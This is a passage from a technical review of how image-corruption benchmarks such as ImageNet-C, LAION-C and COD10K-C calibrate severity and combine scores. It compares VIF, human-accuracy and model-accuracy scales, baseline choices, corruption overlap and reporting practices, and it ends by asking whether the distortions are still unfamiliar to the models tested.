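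Their measure is VIF, short for visual information fidelity. It estimates how much of the information that a person could extract from the original picture survives in the distorted one. The software first splits both pictures into bands of coarse and fine detail. In simplified form, the calculation is

$$\text{VIF}=\frac{\sum\log_2\left(1+\dfrac{g^2\sigma^2}{\sigma_v^2+\sigma_n^2}\right)}{\sum\log_2\left(1+\dfrac{\sigma^2}{\sigma_n^2}\right)}$$

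The sums run over positions and bands. At each position in each band, σ² is the variance of the original detail, *g* is the factor by which the distortion shrinks that detail, and σ<sub>v</sub>² is the variance of the noise the distortion adds. A fixed amount of noise, σ<sub>n</sub>², represents the limits of human vision.

The formula puts blur and noise on one scale. For a detail whose variance is 100 times that of the visual noise, a blur that reduces the detail's amplitude to a third leaves about 54% of the information. Adding noise with eight times the variance of the visual noise, without blur, also leaves about 54%.

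Shen and colleagues define visual change *v* as 1 minus VIF, so 0 means no loss and 1 means total loss. Changes that raise VIF above 1, as a boost in contrast can, also count as 0. In their example, a photograph with a trace of frost has a visual change of 0.005, and one with heavy frost has 0.96.

They call their method visually-continuous corruption robustness (VCR). For each corruption it works as follows:

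1. Draw a random photograph and a random setting from the whole range that the algorithm allows, apply the corruption and calculate *v*. Repeat this 50,000 times.
2. Sort the images into 40 narrow bins by visual change and calculate the model's accuracy in each bin that holds enough images.
3. Fit a smooth curve to these accuracies that can only fall as *v* rises, and that starts from the model's clean accuracy.
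4. Take the area under the curve, which is the average accuracy if every degree of visual change counts equally.

A second version replaces accuracy with consistency, the share of perturbed images on which the model gives the same answer as on the clean originals. This requires no labels, so it can be used when a deployed model's images are unlabelled.

Shen and colleagues also measured how much of the range from 0 to 1 ImageNet-C's five levels reach, counting a bin as covered if it held at least 20 images. These are their results for six of the nine corruptions they compared:

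| Share of the visual-change range covered, % | ImageNet-C | VCR test images |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 59.0 | 100.0 |
| Gaussian blur | 56.4 | 97.4 |
| Shot noise | 46.2 | 59.0 |
| Gaussian noise | 43.6 | 87.2 |
| Motion blur | 33.3 | 97.4 |
| Glass blur | 33.3 | 94.9 |

Almost none of the images in ImageNet-C's Gaussian noise set have a visual change below 0.5, so by this measure even "level 1" removes about half of the visual information. Starting at this severity can change how models rank. A network called SIN did better than a close relative on ImageNet-C's Gaussian noise, but worse when Shen and colleagues included milder noise.

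Their sampling has a weakness with shot noise. The visual change rises so steeply with the setting that uniform draws rarely produce a mild version, so that part of the curve has to be interpolated from its fixed starting point. They describe a way to choose settings that would spread the images more evenly, but consider that it requires too much computation.

VCR removes the need to choose five settings, but counting every degree of change equally is still a convention, as Shen and colleagues acknowledge when they suggest that a system for the Arctic might give more weight to heavy snow. The photographs also differ between bins. For a brightness change, bright scenes probably fill more of the high bins than dark scenes do, so part of the curve's slope may reflect the scenes rather than the corruption. Because the curve can never rise, it would also hide a reversal like the one that vision-language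 models showed under glass blur. Finally, VIF doesn't suit geometric distortions, which rules out the elastic transformation, the corruption that most needs a better scale.

### People on the same scale

Shen and colleagues tested people on 14 corruptions through Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. The 7,718 participants gave about 70,000 answers for corrupted pictures and 50,000 for clean ones, or roughly 16 answers per person. Each picture appeared for 200 milliseconds, and the participant then chose one of 16 categories. This design measures how well a typical person recognises a picture at first glance, with little chance to practise.

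They compared the human curve with the curves of 21 models using two scores. The human-relative model robustness index (HMRI) measures how much of human performance a model matches, and the model robustness superiority index (MRSI) measures how much of a model's performance lies above the human level:

$$\text{HMRI}=1-\frac{A^{h>m}}{A^h},\qquad \text{MRSI}=\frac{A^{m>h}}{A^m}$$

*A<sup>h</sup>* and *A<sup>m</sup>* are the areas under the human and model curves. *A<sup>h>m</sup>* is the area between the curves where the human curve is higher, and *A<sup>m>h</sup>* is the area where the model curve is higher.

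Suppose people average 80% accuracy over the whole range, and a model is 10 points worse than people on the milder half and 6 points better on the other half. The model's average is 78%, so the overall gap looks trivial. Its HMRI is 1 − 0.05/0.80, or about 0.94, and its MRSI is 0.03/0.78, or about 0.04. Together, the two indices show that the model does worse than people on mild corruption and better on heavy corruption.

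For Gaussian noise, no model matched human accuracy over the whole range. The three best models were more accurate than people only when visual change exceeded 0.85, but they were at least as consistent as people at every degree of noise. The gap between people and models was largest for blur. The models date from 2023 or earlier, so the size of the gap is out of date. People also saw the images only briefly, which probably made the gap smaller.

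Shen and colleagues found that, at equal visual change, people did about equally well on Gaussian, shot, impulse and uniform noise. The same was true within a group of five blurs. Some other corruptions had significantly different curves, with people's accuracy starting to fall at different points and falling at different rates. So a given VIF value means roughly equal difficulty for people within each of these two families, but not across all corruptions. Even within a family, it doesn't guarantee equal difficulty for models. Under heavy noise, most models did better with uniform than with Gaussian noise, although the type of noise made little difference to people's accuracy.

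### Equal accuracy

Designers could skip the image metric and match difficulty directly. Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, define severity by how far a distortion lowers human accuracy. They didn't create new images. They re-sorted 65 combinations of distortion and level from an existing collection of people's answers, with four participants per combination, using the score

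$$\Delta=\frac{\bar l_d-\bar l_u}{s_u}$$

Here *l* is the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer, averaged over participants for the distorted pictures (*d*) and the undistorted ones (*u*). The standard deviation of *l* for the undistorted pictures is *s<sub>u</sub>*. The logarithm stretches the scale near the top, so a fall from 95% to 90% counts about as much as a fall from 50% to 32%.

A statistical model then sorted the scores into four groups, from hardly distorted to extreme. The extreme group contained exactly the combinations on which people could only guess. People's errors depended more on the group than on the type of distortion. This is evidence that the score measures something real and that it is a mistake to lump all levels of one distortion together.

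The score still depends on who took part, how long they saw each picture and how many categories they chose from. Four people are also a small sample for placing a combination precisely. And a scale based on human performance would rate some pictures as severe even though models classify them easily, as with LAION-C's Luminance Checkerboard.

Severity can instead be set by a model's accuracy, which is easier to measure at scale because a network can label millions of pictures. *RDumb* (Press, Schneider and colleagues, 2023) did this for Continuously Changing Corruptions (CCC), a benchmark for models that keep adjusting themselves to the unlabelled images they receive. Such a model may improve for a while and then collapse. Press and colleagues held the difficulty steady so that a fall in accuracy during a long test could be attributed to collapse rather than to harder pictures.

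They interpolated ImageNet-C's schedules to get levels from 0 to 5 in steps of 0.25, and applied two corruptions to each picture. The 15 corruptions form 210 ordered pairs, each with 21 × 21 combinations of levels. They tested a ResNet-50 on 5,000 photographs for every combination, or more than 463 million pictures. They then built sequences in which one corruption gradually replaces another. At each step, the program either weakens the first corruption or strengthens the second, whichever keeps the network's accuracy closer to a target of 34%, 17% or 2%.

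The same ResNet-50 scored 34.1%, 17.3% and 1.5% on the finished benchmark. These scores show that the procedure worked, but they don't measure how robust a ResNet-50 is, because Press and colleagues chose the pictures to produce them. The benchmark also can't show which corruptions this network handles badly, because the procedure selects milder noise if the network is weak on noise and stronger blur if it does well on blur.

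Other models are then tested at severities that depend on the ResNet-50's weaknesses. A model that handles noise and blur equally well would find the noisy stretches easy and the blurred ones hard, and a reader could mistake this for a special weakness to blur. On the sequences with a 17% target, the other pretrained networks scored from 12.2% to 47.8% without adapting, so the target describes difficulty only for the ResNet-50.

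The circularity does little harm to CCC's main purpose. Press and colleagues compare adaptation methods that start from the same network, so a fixed starting accuracy is an advantage. They also report that vision transformers keep a stable accuracy over the sequences without adapting, although it is higher than the ResNet-50's. *RDumb++* (2026) also compares adaptation methods on the medium sequences, all with a ResNet-50. This comparison is fair, but it offers no independent evidence that the sequences are the "realistic stress test" the paper describes.

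### One blur and three matching noises

Suppose a designer has settled on a blur and wants a noise level of equal severity. All the numbers in this example are invented. The blurred pictures have an average SSIM of 0.70, a reference model labels 50% of them correctly, and people label 85% correctly. She then measures five strengths of noise:

| Noise, standard deviation | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
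|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average SSIM | 0.70 | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Model accuracy, % | 74 | 66 | 50 | 28 | 12 |
| Human accuracy, % | 95 | 94 | 91 | 85 | 74 |

Matching the noise to the blur by SSIM gives a noise level of 0.04, matching by the model's accuracy gives 0.15, and matching by human accuracy gives 0.25. The highest level is more than six times the lowest, yet the designer could defend each as "equal" to the blur.

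How a researcher matches the severity of noise and blur determines what she concludes about the model. If she matches them on SSIM, the model gets 74% right under noise and 50% under blur, so blur looks like its weakness. If she matches them on human accuracy, it gets 28% under noise and 50% under blur, so noise looks like its weakness. If she matches them on the model's own accuracy, it shows no relative weakness, because the matching has already removed any difference.

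All of these results are correct. The model loses more accuracy to blur than to noise when both cause the same drop in one image metric, SSIM, but it does worse on noise when the two corruptions are equally hard for people. The second finding is probably more useful if the model is meant to replace a person, and the first is hard to use unless SSIM matters for the application.

### Physical and declared quantities

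A designer can also give up on equal strength across types and make each schedule meaningful by itself. Hasan and Peng (2026), in *CrowdCC*, did this for models that count people in crowds. They use 23 corruptions at three levels, called light, moderate and high, and state that a level does not imply equal visible strength or equal counting difficulty across types. They calibrated the levels with four procedures:

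- For effects that correspond to a control on real equipment, they chose settings of that control, such as the exposure for low light or the compression setting of a video encoder.
- For effects whose impact depends on how large people appear, they measured strength relative to the median distance between neighbouring heads in each image. A motion blur therefore has a different length in pixels in a packed stadium and in a sparse street.
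- For rain and snow, they kept properties such as contrast, colour saturation and brightness within the ranges they found in labelled photographs of real bad weather.
- They reviewed corrupted training images to verify that visible evidence still supported the marked heads.

Scaling by head distance addresses the problem that a fixed blur can make a pedestrian unrecognizable while barely affecting a bus. The weather procedure calibrates the corruption against real photographs, which few synthetic benchmarks do, although rain with realistic contrast can still have unrealistic streaks. The final review relies on human judgment again, but it asks reviewers a narrower question than whether a picture looks like level 3.

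Hasan and Peng also rank the corruptions by the damage they do. Blur on distant parts of the scene nearly doubled the counting error on average, while a cast shadow raised it by 11.5%. They rightly limit the claim to their own settings. The calibration does not make the strengths of the corruptions comparable, so a lighter blur or a deeper shadow could have changed the ranking.

*AegisBench* (Vinaykumar and Kamasani, 2026) adds an automatic check of severity levels. The benchmark tests detectors that look for missing people in drone images, using nine corruptions at three levels each. Each corruption has a declared statistic that must move in one direction from level to level. For example, smoke must lower contrast, and motion blur must soften edges. The program measures the statistic on the same 20 images every time and tests whether the averages are in order.

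Eight of the nine corruptions pass directly, but rain does not. Rain streaks add edges while the accompanying blur removes edges, so edge strength doesn't track the amount of rain, and Vinaykumar and Kamasani found no other formula that does. They defined the levels by the settings instead, with 120, 350 and 800 streaks per million pixels, and checked the results by eye.

This test is easy to pass, since a program that removes light from a picture will almost always lower its brightness. Still, a similar check on PSNR or LPIPS would have caught a real mistake in ImageNet-C, whose elastic transformation distorts images less at level 3 than at level 1. Passing it doesn't guarantee that the levels are in order for any single image or that they are evenly spaced. In the corruption that imitates sun glare on water, for example, the glare saturates 1.2% of the picture at level 1, 1.8% at level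 2 and 19% at level 3.

Vinaykumar and Kamasani also stated the levels in physical units where they could. Their low-light levels remove 1.6, 2.9 and 4.5 stops of exposure, where each stop halves the light. A photographer can compare these with familiar conditions. Physical units don't show how often such conditions occur, though, and Vinaykumar and Kamasani say they chose the levels to run from mild to severe without fitting them to measurements from real incidents.

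Their smoke and dust corruptions have similar measurements but differ greatly in difficulty. At level 3, the two have almost the same contrast (0.048 and 0.049) and block a similar amount of light, so a designer who calibrated by contrast alone would have called them equally severe. But on one set of drone images, a detector found 39.1% of the people through the smoke and only 5.8% through the dust. The dust is brown and grainy, while the smoke is grey, and either the colour or the grain might affect detection.

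Even a physical setting such as blur length has to be scaled to something. AegisBench scales motion blur to the size of the frame, so at level 3 it is 100 pixels long in one dataset and 16 in the other. Most people in both datasets have boxes between 32 and 96 pixels across, if the boxes are roughly square. At the same level, the blur can therefore be longer than a person's box in one dataset and only a small fraction of its length in the other. Scaling the blur to the size of the people, as CrowdCC does with head distance, would have avoided this.

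### Choosing what to hold equal

Each method gives up the ability to answer some question, usually the one whose answer it has fixed in advance.

| Method | What it holds equal | What people still choose | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSIM matching (Kar and colleagues; Oei and colleagues) | Average similarity to the clean image | The target values, and whether each type needs its own | Whether noise and blur look equally strong |
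| VIF scale (Shen and colleagues) | Estimated loss of visual information, image by image | The weight of each part of the scale | Anything about geometric distortions |
| Human accuracy (Xu and colleagues) | Difficulty for a group of people | The people, the viewing time and the categories | Which distortions people find hardest at a given severity |
| Model accuracy (Press and colleagues) | Difficulty for one network | The network and the target accuracy | Which distortions that network finds hardest |
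| Physical settings (Hasan and Peng) | A real control, or size relative to the scene | The settings called light, moderate and high | Whether one type is as severe as another |
| Declared statistic (Vinaykumar and Kamasani) | Nothing across types, only the order within each | The statistic and the spacing | Whether one type is as severe as another |

A physical scale is the natural choice for an engineer who wants to know how much fog her camera can tolerate, because she can measure fog on the road but not SSIM. Someone comparing a model with the people who now do its job needs human accuracy, measured under the conditions in which those people work. Model accuracy suits tests like CCC, which aim to keep difficulty steady rather than discover it. SSIM is the hardest to defend as a scale across corruption types, but it is useful for comparing two versions of the same corruption.

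Designers can use more than one scale. Shen and colleagues assign severity after they have made the images, and their procedure works with any quantity measurable on a finished image. A benchmark could publish the physical setting, VIF and LPIPS for every image, and human accuracy for a sample. Readers could then plot the same model's results against each scale and check whether its apparent weakness to noise appears on all of them. If it appears on only one, the finding depends on how severity was calibrated.

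## How far do the designers' choices change scores and rankings?

Testing a model on ImageNet-C produces 75 error rates, one for each corruption at each severity level, plus its error rate on clean images. Researchers nearly always reduce these to one number, which they can calculate in several ways.

### Two formulas, two verdicts

For each corruption *c*, Hendrycks and Dietterich add up a model's error rates *E* over the five levels *s* and divide by the same sum for AlexNet:

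$$\text{CE}_c^f=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E_{s,c}^f}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E_{s,c}^{\text{AlexNet}}}$$

The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average of the 15 results. A second score, relative mCE, subtracts clean error first, so it counts only the errors that the corruptions add:

$$\text{Relative CE}_c^f=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}\left(E_{s,c}^f-E_{\text{clean}}^f\right)}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}\left(E_{s,c}^{\text{AlexNet}}-E_{\text{clean}}^{\text{AlexNet}}\right)}$$

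Lower is better for both, and AlexNet scores 100 by definition.

| Network | Clean error, % | mCE | Relative mCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| ResNet-18 | 30.2 | 84.7 | 103.9 |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9 | 76.7 | 105.0 |
| DenseNet-121 | 25.6 | 73.4 | 92.8 |

ResNet-50 has a clearly better mCE than AlexNet and the smaller ResNet-18, but a worse relative mCE than either. DenseNet-121 beats all three on both scores, although its clean error is slightly higher than ResNet-50's.

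Robustness can also be measured as the share of clean accuracy a network keeps. Over all corruptions and levels, ResNet-50 keeps 51% and AlexNet only 37%, which makes ResNet-50 look far more robust. But AlexNet loses slightly less accuracy in percentage points, 35 against 37, and the two losses are also nearly equal under defocus blur alone. The measures disagree partly because AlexNet's clean accuracy is only 56.5%.

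Someone choosing a model for a foggy harbour should care about its error in fog, whatever its clean accuracy. Relative mCE is meant for researchers who want to know whether a new design resists corruption better than expected from its clean accuracy. Subtraction and division are both meant to adjust for clean accuracy, but here they give opposite results, so anyone claiming that one network is "more robust in itself" needs to specify which they used.

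Relative mCE also gives some corruptions much more weight than others. It divides a model's increase in error on each corruption by AlexNet's, which is 48.8 points for impulse noise and 17.2 for JPEG compression. An extra point of error on JPEG compression therefore counts almost three times as much as one on impulse noise. ResNet-50's worst results are 146 on the elastic transformation and 132 on JPEG compression. Without those two, its relative mCE falls from 105.0 to 99.8, about the same as AlexNet's 100. The elastic transformation is also the corruption whose severity levels are out of order, so it is a poor basis for saying that robustness declined from AlexNet in 2012 to the ResNets.

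### Will any baseline do?

Hendrycks and Dietterich use AlexNet's errors to adjust for difficulty, but they add that "any baseline will do", even one that is always wrong. A counterexample is easy to construct. Suppose a benchmark has two corruptions, on which model A's error rates are 0.40 and 0.60 and model B's are 0.60 and 0.45.

| Reference model's errors | Model A's score | Model B's score | Better model |
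|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 and 0.8 | 0.625 | 0.656 | A |
| 0.9 and 0.6 | 0.722 | 0.708 | B |

The choice of reference model can change how two models rank even when their own errors stay the same. Dividing by the reference model's error gives more weight to corruptions that the reference model handles well. Model A's error rate is 20 points lower than Model B's on the first corruption and 15 points higher on the second, so Model A wins only if the reference model's error on the second corruption is more than three quarters of its error on the first.

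ImageNet-C adjusts for difficulty by dividing a model's error on each corruption by AlexNet's, which gives easier corruptions more weight. AlexNet's average error runs from 56.5% on brightness to 92.3% on impulse noise, so a one-point reduction in error on brightness counts 1.6 times as much as one on impulse noise. In practice this did little harm in 2019. The seven networks in the main results stay in the same order if AlexNet is replaced with a baseline that is always wrong, which amounts to a plain average. The better networks were mostly better on every corruption, and a model that makes fewer errors than another on every corruption ranks higher whatever the baseline. The choice of baseline is more likely to affect the order of models with similar scores and different strengths.

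The always-wrong baseline works only for mCE. Relative mCE divides by the error that corruption adds to the baseline, which is zero for a model that already gets everything wrong.

### Leaving out one distortion

LAION-C averages plain accuracy over its six artificial distortions, so it doesn't need a reference model. The choice of distortions can still affect the scores, and anyone can test how much by recalculating the table that Li and colleagues published.

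| Average accuracy, % | All six | Without Geometric Shapes | Without Stickers |
|---|---|---|---|
| EVA-G | 67.5 | 64.8 | 70.3 |
| EVA02-L | 66.8 | 64.8 | 72.0 |
| ConvNeXt-XXL | 54.8 | 55.3 | 61.6 |
| BEiT-v2-L | 47.7 | 54.9 | 48.5 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 42.3 | 40.6 | 46.1 |
| BEiT-v2-B | 42.2 | 48.4 | 43.8 |

Without the Geometric Shapes distortion, ConvNeXt-XXL's lead over BEiT-v2-L shrinks from 7.1 points to 0.4. The two smaller models from the same families are tied when it is included, but BEiT leads by almost 8 points when it is removed. Both BEiT models scored below 12% on Geometric Shapes, and these low scores account for nearly all of the difference. They may be unreliable, because the paper's figures for another model on this distortion are inconsistent.

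Removing a distortion can also change first place. EVA-G leads the full table, but EVA02-L leads without Stickers, whose top levels hide nearly all of the object. The broad order changes much less. Removing any one distortion leaves the two EVA models as the top two in the detailed table, far ahead of every ResNet.

Li and colleagues say they used enough photographs to make a 3-point difference between models statistically significant. If two models differ by at least that much, a new set of photographs with the same six distortions would probably rank them in the same order. But this doesn't show whether the order would hold with different distortions, and they picked these six from a larger pool. One 7.1-point lead is well above the 3-point threshold, yet it almost disappears when one distortion is removed.

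The comparison between people and models depends on this choice too:

| Average accuracy, % | Mosaic, Vertical Lines, Glitched | Luminance Checkerboard, Geometric Shapes, Stickers |
|---|---|---|
| Best human scores | 64.0 | 46.5 |
| EVA-G | 57.7 | 77.2 |
| EVA02-L | 63.3 | 70.2 |

On the distortions in the first column alone, the best people beat EVA-G by 6 points and roughly tie with EVA02-L, while on those in the second column, EVA-G beats the best people by 31 points. The published conclusion that the best models now match or outperform the best people is a fair description of both columns together, but the size of the models' overall lead mostly reflects how many distortions of each kind the designers included.

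### Two benchmarks, two orders

Li and colleagues also compared the order of 40 models on LAION-C and ImageNet-C, using Kendall's rank correlation. For every pair of models, one checks whether the two benchmarks put them in the same order:

$$\tau=\frac{\text{pairs in the same order}-\text{pairs in opposite order}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

The result was 0.66. If there were no ties, the two benchmarks agreed on which model was better in 83% of pairs and disagreed in 17%, or roughly 130 of the 780 pairs that forty models make.

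Factors other than the distortions probably also lowered the correlation. The ImageNet-C scores come from the full list of 1,000 classes and the LAION-C scores from 16 broad ones, so a model that is good at telling dog breeds apart has an advantage only on ImageNet-C. Li and colleagues also included only models with at least 60% accuracy on ImageNet-C. Weak models that do badly on both benchmarks would have added many pairs that both rank in the same order, so leaving them out probably lowered the correlation. Still, a buyer comparing two good models would have about a one in six chance of getting a different answer by switching benchmarks, and the correlation doesn't show which answer to trust.

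### Gaps that depend on severity

Two models can also swap ranks within one benchmark as the damage increases. *COD10K-C* (Sayem, 2026) tested models that mark the pixels belonging to camouflaged objects, such as an insect on bark. The benchmark applies eight corruptions at five levels to 2,026 photographs. Its main score, Dice, is twice the area shared by the predicted and true regions, divided by the sum of their areas. Scores here are multiplied by 100, so a perfect match scores 100.

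| Dice × 100 | SINet-v2 | RobustCODLite |
|---|---|---|
| Clean photographs | 73.4 | 68.5 |
| Gaussian noise, level 5 | 46.6 | 47.7 |
| Motion blur, level 5 | 43.9 | 56.2 |
| All corruptions and levels | 64.4 | 63.2 |

SINet-v2, an established model, leads Sayem's own model, RobustCODLite, by 4.9 points on clean photographs but trails it by 12.3 under the heaviest motion blur, so their ranking must reverse somewhere in between. Stopping at milder blur would have helped SINet-v2, and adding heavier blur would probably have helped RobustCODLite. The average over all levels puts SINet-v2 slightly ahead and doesn't show the reversal.

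Sayem trained RobustCODLite on the same eight corruptions at levels 1 to 4, which gave it an advantage over SINet-v2. Without that training, its average score over the corruptions falls from 63.2 to 59.1, and SINet-v2's lead grows from about 1 point to 5. Sayem ran this comparison with only one random seed, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The crossing is good evidence that the choice of levels affects the ranking, but weak evidence that RobustCODLite's design is better.

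### Near-duplicates as hidden weights

An average with equal weights counts each corruption as a separate test, even when several test almost the same thing. Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021), in *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks*, proposed a way to detect such overlap. Two corruptions overlap if training a network on one also makes it more robust to the other.

To measure the overlap of corruptions *c*<sub>1</sub> and *c*<sub>2</sub>, they train three copies of a network. The standard copy sees only clean pictures. For the copy *m*<sub>1</sub>, they apply *c*<sub>1</sub> to half of the pictures, and for *m*<sub>2</sub> they apply *c*<sub>2</sub> to half. They then measure *R*, the accuracy that each copy has under a corruption divided by its clean accuracy, and calculate

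$$O=\max\left\{0,\ \frac12\left(\frac{R_{c_2}^{m_1}-R_{c_2}^{\text{std}}}{R_{c_2}^{m_2}-R_{c_2}^{\text{std}}}+\frac{R_{c_1}^{m_2}-R_{c_1}^{\text{std}}}{R_{c_1}^{m_1}-R_{c_1}^{\text{std}}}\right)\right\}$$

Suppose the standard network keeps 40% of its accuracy under noise and 50% under blur. Training on noise raises these to 90% and 60%, and training on blur raises them to 50% and 90%. On blur, noise training adds 10 points and blur training adds 40, a ratio of 0.25. On noise, blur training adds 10 points and noise training adds 50, a ratio of 0.20. The overlap is the average of the two ratios, 0.225. It is 1 for identical corruptions and 0 when training on either corruption gives no protection against the other.

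Laugros and colleagues calculated the overlap between every pair of ImageNet-C's 15 corruptions on a 100-class subset of ImageNet, with very similar results for two network designs. The three kinds of noise overlapped strongly, and the corruptions that damage fine texture (noise, blur, pixelation and JPEG compression) also overlapped significantly. Noise makes up a fifth of the mCE, blur more than a quarter and brightness a fifteenth. The designers set these weights implicitly, through the number of variants of each kind they included.

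The effect shows up in the scores of four training methods that had improved ResNet-50's performance on ImageNet-C. Laugros and colleagues split the benchmark into the eight corruptions that contribute most to the overlap (three noises, four blurs and pixelation) and the other seven. They also added two corruptions that didn't overlap with any in ImageNet-C. "Border" paints the edges of the picture one shade, and "obstruction" covers a square 50 to 120 pixels wide.

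| Corruption error (lower = better) | Eight overlapping | Other seven | Border | Obstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | 81 | 73 | 53 | 63 |
| Stylized ImageNet | 71 | 68 | 56 | 69 |
| AugMix | 66 | 65 | 50 | 63 |
| ANT | 60 | 68 | 58 | 71 |
| DeepAugment | 59 | 63 | 60 | 72 |

Every method helped more with the overlapping corruptions than with the rest. Laugros and colleagues call this a direct consequence of the imbalance, since researchers had used ImageNet-C to judge three of the four methods. This may partly explain the difference, but the ordinary network also made more errors on the overlapping corruptions, which left more room for improvement. More strikingly, three of the four methods made ResNet-50 worse on both border and obstruction, so a better mCE had not brought general robustness.

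ANT's lead over AugMix is fairly resistant to changes in the hidden weights, although it comes entirely from the eight overlapping corruptions and not the other seven. Over all 15, ANT beats AugMix about 64 to 66, and giving the two groups equal weight doesn't change the order. AugMix moves ahead only if the other seven get more than two thirds of the weight, as they would if the eight overlapping ones counted as two, say one noise and one blur.

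In a follow-up, *Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021) sorted 40 corruptions into six groups by their overlapping scores. To check the groups, they measured how many accuracy points each of 21 other models lost to each corruption. Across these models, the losses from two corruptions had an average correlation of 0.67 when both were in the same group and 0.10 when they were in different groups. The grouping therefore holds beyond the networks used to produce it, though one of the six groups was a mixture of corruptions with little in common.

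COD10K-C also seems to contain near-duplicate corruptions. SINet-v2 scores 73.1 on darkened photographs, 72.9 on low contrast and 73.0 on fog, all barely below its clean score, and RobustCODLite's three scores are also within about a point of one another. SINet-v2 leads overall, but if these three corruptions counted as one, RobustCODLite would lead by 62.0 to 61.5. With only two models to compare, this only suggests that the corruptions overlap.

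Removing overlap isn't always right. Images from a camera on a delivery van may have many kinds of blur and hardly any change in contrast, so a benchmark with four blurs could represent them better than a balanced one. Laugros and colleagues say they don't think robustness to several blurs is worth more than robustness to changes in lighting. Designers can't get this value judgement from the overlapping score, but they can use the score to see which weights they have chosen without noticing.

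### One name, several tests

All of these comparisons assume that the models saw the same images. Papers that report results "on ImageNet-C" don't always use the same ones.

Saving the corrupted images as JPEG files can by itself change a model's score substantially. Researchers can either use the released JPEG files or run the corruption code themselves and pass each image to the model directly from memory. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) compares the two methods on an Inception v3 convolutional network trained on noisy images. With level 5 Gaussian noise, the model correctly labelled 57% of the images passed from memory and 10% of those from the released files, although a person can hardly see the difference between the two versions.

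| Accuracy under Gaussian noise, %, averaged over levels | From memory | Released files |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Inception v3 | 40.3 | 36.6 |
| Inception v3 trained on noise | 67.5 | 40.3 |

Training on noise adds 27 points when measured from memory but 4 when measured on the files. The choice also reverses some results. The ordinary network does better at every level of fog and reduced contrast when measured from memory. On the files, the noise-trained network is ahead at levels 1 to 3 of both, although by only 0.1 points for fog at level 3.

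The paper attributes the difference to compression. Image size may also have contributed, because Inception v3 usually takes images 299 pixels wide and the standard ImageNet-C images are 224 pixels wide. Hendrycks and Dietterich also offer a larger edition for such networks, but results from the two editions are not interchangeable.

The difference between that paper's two overall averages also partly reflects which corruptions each one covers. The 45.0% for the ordinary network on images from memory covers only 11 corruptions. The researchers left out Gaussian noise, which they had used to train one of the models, and could not get three other corruptions to run. The table for the released files includes at least one of those three.

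*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) separately tests corruptions generated in memory and corruptions loaded from the released, compressed image files. Most of its 38 corruption tests come in pairs, one of each kind. The in-memory versions use the researchers' own faster code, so a difference in scores within a pair could come from the compression or from the code.

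The method of resizing also matters when images are resized after noise is added. Averaging blocks of pixels weakens the noise, while nearest-neighbour resizing leaves it at full strength, because it keeps some pixels unchanged and discards the rest. Two teams could therefore shrink the same level 5 files to the same size and test their models on very different amounts of noise. *When Does Contrastive Visual Representation Learning Work?* used nearest-neighbour resizing but avoided this problem by resizing before adding corruptions.

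Some teams rebuild the benchmark or use only a small part of it. Li and colleagues made a 16-class version of ImageNet-C using code that Michaelis and colleagues had rewritten for object detection, with a different motion-blur routine. Their comparison is fair because all the models were tested on the same images, but the scores shouldn't be compared with published ImageNet-C results. *SwordBench* uses only Gaussian and shot noise at level 4 in its main ImageNet-C tests, because those two lowered accuracy consistently across the networks tried. That choice is sensible for finding cases that need repair, but the results don't measure robustness across the benchmark.

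Other benchmarks borrow the "-C" and the five levels and fill them with settings of their own. COD10K-C is an example:

| Range from level 1 to level 5 | ImageNet-C | COD10K-C |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise, standard deviation on a 0–1 scale | 0.08–0.38 | 0.03–0.16 |
| Gaussian blur, setting in pixels | 1–6 | 0.8–2.5 |
| JPEG quality (lower = more damage) | 25–7 | 70–20 |
| Brightness | Brightens, by 0.1–0.5 | Darkens, to 85–30% |

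COD10K-C's strongest noise falls between ImageNet-C's levels 2 and 3, and its strongest JPEG compression is only a little harsher than ImageNet-C's lightest. The two benchmarks' "brightness" corruptions change the image in opposite directions. Sayem publishes the settings, so readers can find these differences. If a paper with settings like these gave only the corruption names and the number of levels, its benchmark would wrongly appear comparable to ImageNet-C.

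### What a paper has to report

*Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting* (Windmann, Wittenberg and colleagues, 2026) is a good example of how to report robustness. It tests programs that predict quantities such as air pollution from past sensor readings, after adding one of eight faults to those readings. It separately reports the error on clean data, the degradation under the most damaging fault, and the highest error under any fault, so a reader can see whether a program is accurate, stable or both.

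Windmann and colleagues also publish the mildest and strongest settings of each fault and how they sample between them. Missing data ranges from no gap to a gap of half the input history. They state that they standardised the strongest settings for comparison and did not estimate them from how often faults occur in the field. Another advantage of reporting the result for the worst fault is that adding a near-duplicate of a mild fault can't change it. But the score then depends heavily on which fault the designers allowed to become most severe.

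For image corruptions, another team needs the following to compare its scores with published ones:

- which release of the images the researchers used, or which version of the code and which random seed, and whether they saved the images as JPEGs
- the image size, the resizing method, and whether resizing came before or after the corruption
- the settings behind each severity level, and any corruptions or levels left out, with the reason
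- which distortions the models saw in training
- the clean error and the error for every corruption at every level, for each model and for any reference model

The full set of errors is the most useful item, and for ImageNet-C it is only 76 numbers per model. From these, a reader can calculate either kind of mCE, change the reference, merge near-duplicates or apply weights that suit her own camera. Li and colleagues' main table gives only an average for each distortion, so a reader can remove Stickers altogether but can't remove just its two most doubtful levels.

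Authors could also recalculate every close comparison with each corruption left out in turn, which takes no new experiments. On LAION-C, the best model, EVA-G, leads the second best, EVA02-L, by 0.7 points. Leaving out one corruption at a time would give results ranging from a 2.3-point lead for EVA-G without Glitched to a 1.7-point deficit without Stickers. A table with this range beside the overall lead would show that the benchmark doesn't settle which model is better.

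## Are the distortions still unfamiliar to the models tested?

A network's score on ImageNet-C can improve because the network handles corruptions it wasn't trained on better, which is what Hendrycks and Dietterich wanted to measure. It can also improve because the network's training images have become more similar to the corrupted test images, even if no test images have leaked into the training set.

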